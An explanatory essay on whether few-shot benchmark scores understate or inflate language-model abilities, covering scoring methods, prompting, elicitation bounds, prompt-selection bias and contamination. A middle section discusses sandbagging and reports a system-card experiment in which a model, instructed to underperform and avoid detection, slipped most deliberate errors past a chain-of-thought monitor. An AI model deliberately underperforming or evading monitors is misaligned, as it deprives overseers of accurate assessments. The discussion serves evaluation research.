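# Do few-shot evaluations understate what deployed language models can do?

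## Few-shot evaluation and what it is compared with

Few-shot evaluation is a way of testing a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. The tester puts a handful of solved examples, called demonstrations, into the model's input (the prompt), adds a new question of the same kind, and checks the answer. A test with no demonstrations is zero-shot, a test with one is one-shot, and a test with dozens to thousands is many-shot. The test does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. When a model does a task better because of what is in the prompt, researchers call this in-context learning.

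Developers have published few-shot scores since 2020, and readers tend to treat them as measures of what a model can do. For about as long, people have suspected that the scores are too low. This is hard to settle because a score can only be too low compared with something, and different critics have different comparisons in mind.

### The prompt and the scoring

Suppose the question is which river runs through Cairo. A zero-shot prompt can be as short as this:

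```
Question: Which river runs through Cairo?
Answer:
```

A three-shot prompt for the same question puts three demonstrations in front of it:

```
Question: Who wrote Middlemarch?
Answer: George Eliot

Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
Answer: Mercury

Question: What is the capital of Peru?
Answer: Lima

Question: Which river runs through Cairo?
Answer:
```

The demonstrations add a pattern, in which a bare name follows each question, but no information about Egypt. Given the zero-shot prompt, a model may well write "Nile", but it could also plausibly write a paragraph on Egyptian geography or a list of further quiz questions.

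One way of scoring never lets the model write at all. The tester fixes some options, say Nile, Congo, Niger and Zambezi, and software computes how probable each one is as a continuation of the prompt. Models handle text in tokens (words or fragments of words), so the score of option $a_i$ after prompt $x$ is a sum over the option's tokens:

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the raw sum of token log-probabilities favours short options, because each additional token lowers it. Testers therefore often divide the sum by the option's length, or subtract the option's log-probability without the question. They also choose a prompt format. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software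 scores the full text of each answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the software scores the letters.

The other way is to let the model write and then extract an answer by rule, for instance by taking the first line and comparing it with the key. A rule that requires an exact match marks "Cairo lies on the Nile" wrong, even though a human reader would accept it. The extraction rule, the prompt format, any tools and the handling of long inputs together make up the harness, the software around a model in a test. Sometimes testers have no choice of method. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which presents a collection of university-level mathematics questions, reports log-probability scores for models with public weights but uses generated answers for closed models, because their probabilities are not accessible.

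The scoring method can change a model's score substantially, and not always in the same direction. On one cybersecurity test, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by option probabilities and 45.7% by generated text, while Qwen3.6 went from 59.2% to 85.9%. Gemma-4 therefore leads by 27 points or trails by 40, depending on the method.

### GPT-3 and the few-shot format

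Before 2020, people usually got a language model to do a task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights through further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted to avoid fine-tuning. They argued that collecting a dataset for every new task is laborious, and that a model trained on narrow data can learn accidental patterns in it. People, by contrast, can often do a new language task after one sentence of instruction or a couple of examples.

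They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), and ran it on more than two dozen datasets with zero, one and a few demonstrations and no fine-tuning. "A few" meant as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in, typically 10 to 100. Where a task had separate development data, they tried several numbers of demonstrations there and took the best one to the test. Three of the results, in per cent correct:

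| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

These figures are old and are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but they show why the format caught on and how uneven its effect was. The demonstrations raised the TriviaQA score by about seven points, though the comparison is slightly inexact because the few-shot figure comes from a test server and the others from development data. On WebQuestions, the score nearly tripled. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions there, or the style of the answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had trained on.

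LAMBADA is the most instructive of the three. The right completion is always a single word, but a standard language model "has no way of knowing this detail", as the paper puts it, so it also gives probability to longer continuations that are good English. GPT-3 scored ten points higher with demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank format than with no demonstrations. The zero-shot test used a different format, without the blank, so the gain can't be credited to the demonstrations alone. With only one demonstration, GPT-3 did worse than with none, perhaps, the paper suggests, because models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

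The approach took little work, since researchers could run one model on dozens of tests without training it in between, and the results improved with model size. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduced the most striking graph, which showed few-shot accuracy rising faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy, averaged over 42 benchmarks (standard test sets).

When the GPT-3 paper came out, nobody presented its few-shot scores as the most the model could do. Brown and colleagues wrote that the main disadvantage of the few-shot method was that its results had so far been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models, and they left fine-tuning GPT-3 to later work. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist defended a sceptical post about the paper and expected a fine-tuned GPT-3 to beat the few-shot version by a wide margin on most tasks. One reply pointed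 to a user who had closed half the gap on one task (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) just by rewriting the prompt. The two sides disagreed about nearly everything else in the paper, but both thought the model could do better than its published few-shot scores.

### Base models and post-trained models

GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text. Nearly all deployed models are post-trained, meaning that the developer trained a base model further to follow instructions, converse or reason. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a typical sequence. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses comes first, then reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and then distillation, in which the model learns to match specialised teacher models.

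A base model continues its prompt as if it were the beginning of a document. A bare question gives little indication of what kind of document that is. The next line would be another question in an exam paper, but it may be a joke on a forum. Even people can find a bare request unclear. Brown and colleagues give the example of someone who is asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" and cannot tell what the table should include. Demonstrations remove most of that doubt for a base model because they show several times what follows a question in this particular text, and the model has no other sure evidence of what the tester is asking for.

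Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 open models on multiple-choice questions. They ended the prompt with "the correct answer is:" for base models and "what is the correct answer?" for instruction-tuned ones. They also turned each option into a plain statement and checked which statement the model found most probable without being asked a question. Instruction tuning made only a limited difference to accuracy on these statement rankings, but a much larger one to accuracy on prompted answers. Prompting also overtook statement ranking at smaller model sizes for instruction-tuned models than for base models. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves a model's ability to turn what it learned in training into an answer in the requested form. That is an interpretation, and statement ranking is itself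 sensitive to phrasing, but it fits the idea that base models struggle with bare questions partly because of how the questions are asked.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly models can do on questions asked without demonstrations. Experts marked the answers of 17 models to open-ended questions on linguistics and literature. On the 222 questions used for the comparison, DeepSeek V3 Base earned 2.7% of the available marks and its post-trained version earned 40.5%. A 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral earned 2.5% before post-training and 34.9% after. Foster and colleagues credit post-training with making the models' knowledge usable. But the prompts and output limits also differed between the base and post-trained models, and no base model got demonstrations, so the gap reflects both abilities the base models lacked and abilities that a bare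 question failed to bring out.

Developers have adapted by testing base and post-trained models differently. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on an open search system, states that base models should be tested on benchmarks that do not require instruction following. DeepSeek tested the base version of its V4.1-Flash with 5 demonstrations on MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), 8 on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and 25 on SimpleQA-Verified (short facts). It used none on HumanEval, where the model completes a piece of code and the prompt already shows the form of the answer. DeepSeek tested the post-trained version on hard reasoning problems and on agent tasks, which take many steps and often tools, and listed harnesses and sampling settings instead of demonstrations. The division is not strict. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a family of open models, lists the older exam benchmark MMLU twice,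 once zero-shot in the chat format and once with four demonstrations outside it, but lists MMLU-Pro with five demonstrations inside the chat format.

There is also some direct evidence that demonstrations suit base models. Qian and colleagues compared test set-ups on 26 small base models in four languages, and using five demonstrations worked better than using none in 70% of the comparisons. They judged the set-ups on whether scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently, rather than on accuracy. A developer needs to know these things in the middle of training.

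Anyone who compares a published few-shot score with their experience of a chat product may be comparing two different models, because the score often comes from the base model, while the product runs on the post-trained one.

### Three scores, and two meanings of "understate"

A **few-shot score** is a model's accuracy under one stated few-shot prompt format on a stated set of questions. An MMLU score reported without its format is ambiguous, because the same model can score very differently in different formats. In *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, one of the base models tested scored 77.35% on MMLU in the default format, 71.91% with five demonstrations and 49.18% in the cloze format.

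Elicitation is any procedure meant to get a model to show an ability: prompting, tools, sampling many answers, fine-tuning. The **best elicited score** is the highest accuracy the model reaches under any procedure in a stated set of permitted procedures. Write $S(p)$ for the accuracy under procedure $p$, $f$ for the few-shot format and $\mathcal{P}$ for the permitted set. Then the few-shot score $F$ and the best elicited score $E$ are

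$$F = S(f), \qquad E = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} S(p)$$

If $\mathcal{P}$ includes $f$, then $E$ cannot be smaller than $F$, and the only open question is how large the gap is. Adding procedures to the set can raise $E$ but never lower it, so a best elicited score means very little unless the set is stated. For example, DeepSeek-AI reports that V4.1-Flash averages 67.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks at a low setting for reasoning effort and 76.3% at the highest. Whether the set should include fine-tuning depends on the purpose. It is necessary for assessing what strangers could make of publicly released weights, but not for choosing a chat subscription.

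The **deployment score**, $D$, is accuracy on the same kind of task in the product as people use it, with its own instructions, tools, memory and users. It has to be measured separately because the same prompts can score differently in a chat product and through the programming interface (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*).

"Few-shot scores understate what models can do" may therefore mean that $F$ is below $E$, which is a claim about ability, or that $F$ is below $D$, which is a claim about use. Neither claim implies the other. $D$ can fall below $F$ if the product's instructions interfere with the task or if users leave out information the model needs. $D$ can also rise above $E$ if the product has a search tool that the permitted set excludes.

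Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of tax questions correctly with five demonstrations in the prompt. After fine-tuning on similar questions, the best of the permitted procedures, it answers 85% correctly. In a chat product, where users describe their own situations in their own words, it answers 60% of comparable questions correctly. The few-shot score is then 15 points below the model's ability and 10 points above its performance in use.

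Researchers and users interpret few-shot scores in three main ways. They may treat a score as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better elicitation would show more ability. They may consider it inflated, because test questions may have leaked into the training data or because tidy test conditions raise the score. Or they may use it only to compare models, since it is good for ranking them under identical conditions but a poor guide to how much any of them can do.

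## The case for reading few-shot scores as lower bounds

OpenAI let outside users try GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and some soon noticed that rewriting a failed prompt often made it work. On 17 July, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) tweeted a rule for other users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." (Sampling means letting the model write an answer.) He added that nearly every time GPT-3 had failed him, he had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, so he considered the failure his own. Arram Sabeti (2020) made the same point in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, writing that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

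The argument is that success on a few-shot test is stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A model that correctly translates a sentence it has never seen must have something in its weights that makes this possible, because a short prompt contains no French dictionary. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have continued the prompt as a different kind of text from the one the tester intended. In a longer essay on GPT-3, Gwern compares this to testing a child's IQ. A child can very easily get a low score on purpose but is unlikely to get a high one by accident, so a low score from an unwilling child means little. He writes that "the question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." One of his examples is the word-meaning task from the LessWrong discussion, on which GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's paper and, he reports, above 70%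 with better prompting.

This argument needs a limit, because otherwise no test could ever count against a model. Gwern asks critics to try several prompts, check the sampling settings and look at where the answers go wrong, and he accepts some failures as evidence against the model. When he tested GPT-3 on parity, a task with the answer 0 or 1, the model gave the two answers almost exactly equal probability however many demonstrations he added. If the prompt had been the problem, the output would probably have shown some other pattern, such as a strong preference for one answer or a drift into unrelated text.

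Suppose a tester thinks it as likely as not that a model can do a task, and that a model with the ability would still fail on half of all reasonable prompts. One failed prompt then lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 1/2 to 1/3. Five independent failures lower it to 1/33, or about 3%. But five prompts by the same author are hardly independent, since they probably share whatever misunderstanding spoiled the first one. Similarly, if a benchmark puts a thousand questions in a single format and that format causes the failures, the low score is closer to one failed prompt than to a thousand.

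### Translation without demonstrations

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) is the best-known early test of the idea. Reynolds and McDonell objected to the title of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, because they thought GPT-3 often learns nothing from the demonstrations in its prompt. They argued that the demonstrations mainly help the model locate a task it learned in training. Their clearest example is translation, since a handful of sentence pairs is too little to learn French from. If they are right, a few-shot score depends partly on how well the particular prompt picks out the task, and another prompt might do it better, perhaps with no demonstrations.

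They tried this on French-to-English translation with two smaller versions of GPT-3. They reran OpenAI's prompt format and compared it with two of their own. The "simple colon" prompt contains only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, and the French sentence. The "master translator" prompt presents the next line as the work of a masterful French translator. The scores are in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how much a translation overlaps with a human reference.

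| Prompt | Demonstrations | 6.7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the larger model, the simple colon prompt with no demonstrations beat the rerun of OpenAI's format with ten demonstrations, 33.3 to 27.9. Adding ten demonstrations to the colon prompt barely raised its score, and adding only one lowered it by nearly six points. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that the model had treated the single demonstration as part of a continuing story. On the smaller model, the colon prompt scored slightly below OpenAI's ten-demonstration format, and only the master translator prompt scored above that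 format.

When GPT-3 failed zero-shot under OpenAI's format, it often didn't attempt the task at all. It continued with another French sentence, or printed blanks as if for a pupil to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell therefore recommend that benchmarks report scores both with and without such cases. They expected that removing them would bring the zero-shot and 64-shot scores much closer together, but they didn't run that analysis.

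This experiment is small, covering one language pair and models that are now six years old. OpenAI's own figures, with 64 demonstrations, are still the highest in the table, but they are hard to compare with the rest. The rerun of OpenAI's one-demonstration prompt scored seven to ten points below the published result, so something besides the wording must have differed. The experiment does show that a model given ten demonstrations in a standard format can score several points lower than it does with a plainer prompt.

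Reynolds and McDonell also suspected a fault in the usual format for exam questions. When each demonstration is a question followed by only a letter, the prompt pushes the model to answer in its next token, without intermediate steps. They thought this partly explained why GPT-3 scored barely above chance on some sections of the MMLU exam benchmark, and they proposed prompts that lead the model to work through the options before answering.

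### The bound and its conditions

In mathematical form, the existence argument follows from the definition of the best elicited score $E$ as a maximum. Take $S(p)$ to be expected accuracy, averaged over new questions of the kind in the test and over any randomness in how the model chooses its words. A maximum is at least as large as every member of its set, so if the few-shot format $f$ is permitted,

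$$E = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} S(p) \;\geq\; S(f) = F.$$

This proof requires no assumptions about how models work, and it holds for BLEU or any other score where higher is better. But it applies to a published number only if several conditions are met.

A few-shot score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the few-shot format is among the permitted procedures and the tester ran it on that same model. A base model's few-shot score is not a lower bound for the post-trained model in a chat product, because further training can weaken some abilities as well as strengthen others.

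No permitted prompt may give the answers away. If one of them contains the answer key, $E$ is 100% and the inequality is true but useless. If the few-shot prompt leaks answers, $F$ measures copying. Leaks can be hard to spot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's current flagship model, describes a test in which the model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target. OpenAI had withheld the number of correct answers, but a variable name in the test software included the words "single_true", and some earlier versions of the model inferred from it that only one answer was correct. Human help can also leak answers. Reynolds and McDonell mention early demonstrations in which a person led GPT-3 through a mathematics problem step by step, which makes it unclear how much of the success belongs to the model.

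A prompt also has to be tested on new questions, because one that improves a model's answers to the questions its author had in mind may not help with others. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested a prompt meant to make GPT-3 answer nonsense questions with "Yo be real". He added three demonstrations and the option of answering "I don't know", then asked new questions. GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to questions that made sense, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones.

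Test items can also fail to be fresh because they were in the model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been shown, then recalled another publicly known flaw and exploited that one instead. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Neither of these is a few-shot test, but the same condition applies to few-shot tests.

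Finally, the tester must not have chosen the prompt by its score on the same questions, because the highest score among many prompts is partly luck and can exceed the true $E$.

Even when all this holds, nobody observes $F$ directly. A tester sees the share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions that the model got right, and that share varies from one sample of questions to the next. The Wilson interval is a standard way to allow for this:

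$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a two-sided 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. With 70 right answers out of 100, the interval runs from 60.4% to 78.1%, so the lower bound on $E$ is about 60%. With 700 out of 1,000, the lower bound rises to about 67%. A tester who cares only about the lower end can use a one-sided 95% limit, which is about 62% for 70 out of 100.

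The lower bound is on accuracy, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 40 at random will average 70 correct answers.

### What a lower bound leaves open

The inequality contains no $D$, so it can't bound the deployment score. In an early case, as Gwern tells it, Davis and Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong by using AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. The game's developers had fine-tuned the model on adventure stories, blocked certain tokens and cut off the earlier part of long conversations, which improved the game but made the answers worse. The one-half figure probably overstates the effect of these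 changes. If a model answers somewhat at random, retesting only its failures will always turn up a few correct answers, and Gwern mentions no retest of the questions it had got right.

A lower bound also puts no upper limit on ability. This hardly matters to someone choosing a model for a job, since it is useful to know that the model can score at least 70%. But a developer who wants to show that a model is safe to release has to argue that nobody will get it to do something dangerous, and a low score under one prompt gives little support for that.

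Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, gives a formal version of this argument for tasks with finitely many situations and actions. Any behaviour a tester has already elicited gives a lower bound on the best achievable result. To get an upper bound, the tester needs near-optimal results on a whole family of probe tasks, and the number of probes can grow exponentially with the number of situations. Since a tester usually cannot tell whether a result is near-optimal, the theorem offers little practical help with the upper bound.

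*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines elicitation more narrowly than most people do, as a procedure that gives an upper bound on what a model might achieve in deployment. It distinguishes two bounds that a developer may need.

Redwood uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for testing what people could get out of the model. The developer hires a red team, a group that tries to misuse the model, to stand in for real attackers. If the team has more labour and skill than the attackers, whatever it fails to achieve is probably out of their reach too. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the likely lone terrorists together. The comparison doesn't hold for a model with public weights, because no developer can hire a team that matches the entire research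 community, including whatever methods it invents later. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can at least repeat the tests as methods improve.

Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns the capabilities that deployment inputs could bring out in a model without a skilled attacker. The main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. One remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and then test it again. For this to give an upper bound, the model must also sandbag on the training tasks, the training signal must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must remove the behaviour. Each of these conditions can fail. For example, suppose a developer trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only on collusion, and collusion is one of the test tasks, it never sandbags during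 training, so the training can't penalise it for doing so.

Human examples can also lead a model to perform below its ability. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model trained to imitate the experts might do worse than one using its own methods.

A few-shot score doesn't set an upper limit on what a determined attacker could get a model to do, because the attacker can try thousands of prompts, far more than one tester with five demonstrations. It also doesn't show the most a model can do if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, because demonstrations don't change the weights and so can't train that behavior away.

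Researchers have made serious attempts to establish an upper bound. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them for dangerous work and tested them on biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned models scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be under its "High" risk level in both areas, and this result contributed to the decision to publish. The comparison is far more informative than a few-shot score would have been, but it still assumes that outsiders won't find a much better way to fine-tune the models. Redwood thinks such an assumption is hardest to defend when a model's weights are published, since nobody can withdraw them.

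### How developers and the EU word the point

The clearest official text on the subject is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix requires companies that sign to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise "under-elicitation", the failure to bring out an ability that the model has. Examples of these methods include prompt engineering, tools, fine-tuning and additional computing time during the test.

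Under the same appendix, the methods must match both the capabilities of likely misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. A single test set-up will rarely do both, because matching misusers' capabilities resembles Redwood's human-bounding elicitation, while matching expected use is closer to measuring the deployment score.

Within about a month, OpenAI has called its evaluation results both an upper bound and a lower bound on capabilities. In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI writes that it tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". In the card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, it writes that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", since other prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more. "Lower bound" is the accurate term, because maximum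 reasoning effort is the limit of only one setting, and procedures that OpenAI didn't try could still produce better results.

The Astra card contains another "upper bound". The model refuses some biology questions, which lowers its score for reasons unrelated to ability, so OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this adjustment raised the score from 63.3% to 90.0%, above the expert threshold of 80%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the model separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give about 86% on the same numbers. OpenAI's adjusted score is a true upper limit on what the model could have scored in that run without refusals, but it doesn't account for questions the model answered wrongly and might have answered correctly with a better prompt.

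OpenAI also told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection as well, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The monitor had caught nearly all such questions with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is no evidence that it sandbags of its own accord, but the result does make chain-of-thought monitoring, a common safeguard, look weaker. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of checking its own dangerous-capability tests by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for sandbagging and refusals. He doubts that developers can count on a sandbagging model to keep writing down what it is doing.

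Calling a score a lower bound doesn't stop a developer from using it as reassurance. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests OpenAI gave it related to designing new biological threats, and OpenAI concluded that it did not have to treat the model as "Critical", its highest risk level, in biology. That conclusion also assumes that better elicitation would not close the gaps. OpenAI did some work to support this assumption. It gave the model tools and also tested a version trained not to refuse, which did slightly better than the standard model on two of the tests and slightly worse on another. Some of the gaps are wide. On the remaining test, which asks the model to predict how well variants of a virus shell will package, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

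## The case that few-shot scores are inflated

Critics argue that few-shot scores are too high because they often depend on more examples than the prompt contains. When a model scores 70% with five demonstrations, the tester may have used hundreds of other examples to choose the prompt, or the model's training data may have included the same task many times. If the tester tried many prompts and published the best result, part of the score may also be luck.

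Only some of these complaints mean that the model is less able than its score suggests. If someone tuned a prompt on a thousand examples, the model may still score 70% with it on new questions, and then only the claim that five examples were enough is inflated. But a prompt that scored well by luck will probably score lower the next time someone uses it.

### Prompts tuned on many examples

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected to how researchers chose their prompts. Brown and colleagues, for instance, had used separate labelled examples to choose the wording of GPT-3's prompts and the number of demonstrations. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the tester must make every decision, including how to word the prompt, using only a handful of examples. They also thought researchers' comparisons were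 unfair. Anyone with a thousand labelled examples for choosing a prompt could fine-tune a model on them instead, so a tuned prompt should be compared with a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

To find out how much the extra examples had helped, they gave nine models, ranging from 82 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, five examples per task. Their main test was LAMA, which tests models on facts such as Dante's birthplace. It covers 41 kinds of fact, and they had about 12 candidate wordings for each. They then chose a wording by two rules that use only the five examples.

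Cross-validation puts four of the examples in the prompt as demonstrations and checks how probable the model finds the correct answer to the fifth. It does this five times, leaving out a different example each time, and averages the results. If $D$ is the set of $N$ examples, $(x_k, y_k)$ is the $k$-th question with its answer, and $a$ is a candidate wording, the rule picks the wording with the lowest

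$$\text{CV}(a) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log P(y_k \mid x_k, D_{\neq k}, a)$$

where $D_{\neq k}$ means all the examples except the $k$-th.

Minimum description length goes through the examples in order. The model predicts the first answer with no demonstrations, the second with one, and so on until it predicts the fifth with four:

$$\text{MDL}(a) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log P(y_k \mid x_k, D_{1:k-1}, a)$$

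The name comes from information theory, where the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability is the length of the message needed to convey it. A wording that makes the right answers more probable allows a shorter message. Because the order of the examples affects a model's answers, Perez and colleagues averaged both measures over all 120 orders of the five examples.

Neither rule worked well. On average, the wordings they selected scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best wording and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation selected the best wording 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick. Across all model sizes, choosing by either rule had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13% compared with the average wording. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve results on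 the models small enough to test this way, and neither did more computation. A smaller model with a tuned prompt often beat a larger model whose prompt came from one of the two rules, so readers of a published comparison could easily mistake the tuning for progress in the models.

Perez and colleagues found the same problem in ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples. ADAPET was then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, but its developers had chosen its training settings using extra labelled data. It averaged 77.2% with the best of 16 combinations of two settings, but 73.0% with settings chosen by cross-validation. The lower score is below the 73.9% average over all 16 combinations and below the published scores of two earlier methods that ADAPET had seemed to beat.

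### The best of many prompts

A reported score is also biased upwards if the tester used the same questions to pick the prompt, even when nobody has made a mistake and the model has never seen the questions. Testers can avoid this bias by picking the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

Suppose ten prompts are all useless, so the model guesses at random on 100 two-choice questions with each one. It will get 50 right per prompt on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance of getting 58 or more right is 6.7% for any one prompt, but $1 - 0.933^{10}$, or about 50%, for at least one of the ten. A tester who reports only the best prompt's score will therefore report 58% or higher about half the time, even though the model's true accuracy is 50%.

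Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give the exact formula for the expected best score. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ of $n$ questions right. The best of $t$ independent guessers gets at most $k$ right only if all of them do, which has probability $F(k)^t$. The expected best accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right]$$

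On 100 questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.7%, close to the 57.5% that Yauney and Mimno give. With 200 prompts, the average rises to about 64%. Using a larger test reduces this inflation much more than trying fewer prompts. On 1,000 questions, the best of ten guessers averages about 52.4%, and according to Yauney and Mimno, a tester would need more than 10,000 prompts to reach 57.5% by luck.

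The bias isn't confined to guessing. If $\hat S(p)$ is the accuracy of prompt $p$ on the questions in the test and $S(p)$ is its true accuracy, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_p \hat S(p)\right] \;\geq\; \max_p S(p)$$

because the highest observed score is at least as high as the observed score of the truly best prompt, which is right on average. Ten prompts that all have a true accuracy of 80% would produce a best score of about 86% on 100 questions if their errors were independent. In practice, different prompts tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes the bias smaller. It also shrinks when one prompt is much better than the others, since that prompt will usually win without luck.

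Perez and colleagues' comparison has some of this bias. They picked the best wording by its accuracy on about 120 test questions, then measured how far their two rules fell short of that same accuracy. With 12 equally good wordings and independent errors, luck alone would put the best about seven points above the average, which is as large as the shortfall they reported. The true bias is probably much smaller, because the wordings were not equally good. The worst did far worse than average, and a wording that was best for one model also did reasonably well with models of similar size. Still, choosing a prompt with only five examples may lower accuracy by somewhat less than 5 to 7 points.

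Yauney and Mimno used their formula to replace the usual baseline for guessing, which assumes that the tester tried only once. They tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a collection of small, deliberately difficult tests, with one, two and four demonstrations. They had compressed the models' weights to make the tests harder. In each of the 288 experiments, they tried up to 200 choices of demonstrations and kept the best score. That score beat the usual baseline in 255 experiments but the corrected one in only 199. So 56 of the 255 results that would normally have counted as better than guessing, or 22%, were no better than the best score expected from an equal number of random guessers.

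Five of the 16 tasks, including one about logical fallacies and one about identifying languages, account for 51 of the 56 doubtful results. On half of the tasks, the two baselines never disagreed. Stronger models also gave fewer doubtful results. When Yauney and Mimno reanalysed other researchers' published experiments, 3.3% and 6.0% of above-chance results failed the corrected baseline in two sets with ten prompts each, and 9.8% failed it in a set with 320 prompt templates. Failing the corrected baseline doesn't prove that a model was guessing, because the formula assumes independent guesses and a model's answers under similar prompts are not independent.

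The corrected baseline can only identify scores that might be entirely due to luck. It can't show that a published 86% should be 80%. To correct such a score, a reader would need to know how many prompts the tester tried, and few papers report this. Yauney and Mimno checked a random sample of 20 papers on in-context learning from EMNLP 2023, a large conference on language processing. Six reported using several prompts. Three of those stated that they gave the highest score, and only one of the three reported how many times it had used the evaluation questions.

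### Task contamination

A model's training data can also contain examples of a task that a tester presents as new, a problem that *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) names in its title. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) explains that this problem is broader than leaked test questions. A model trained on thousands of labelled film reviews may never have seen any of the reviews in a particular test, but it isn't learning to rate reviews from the five in its prompt.

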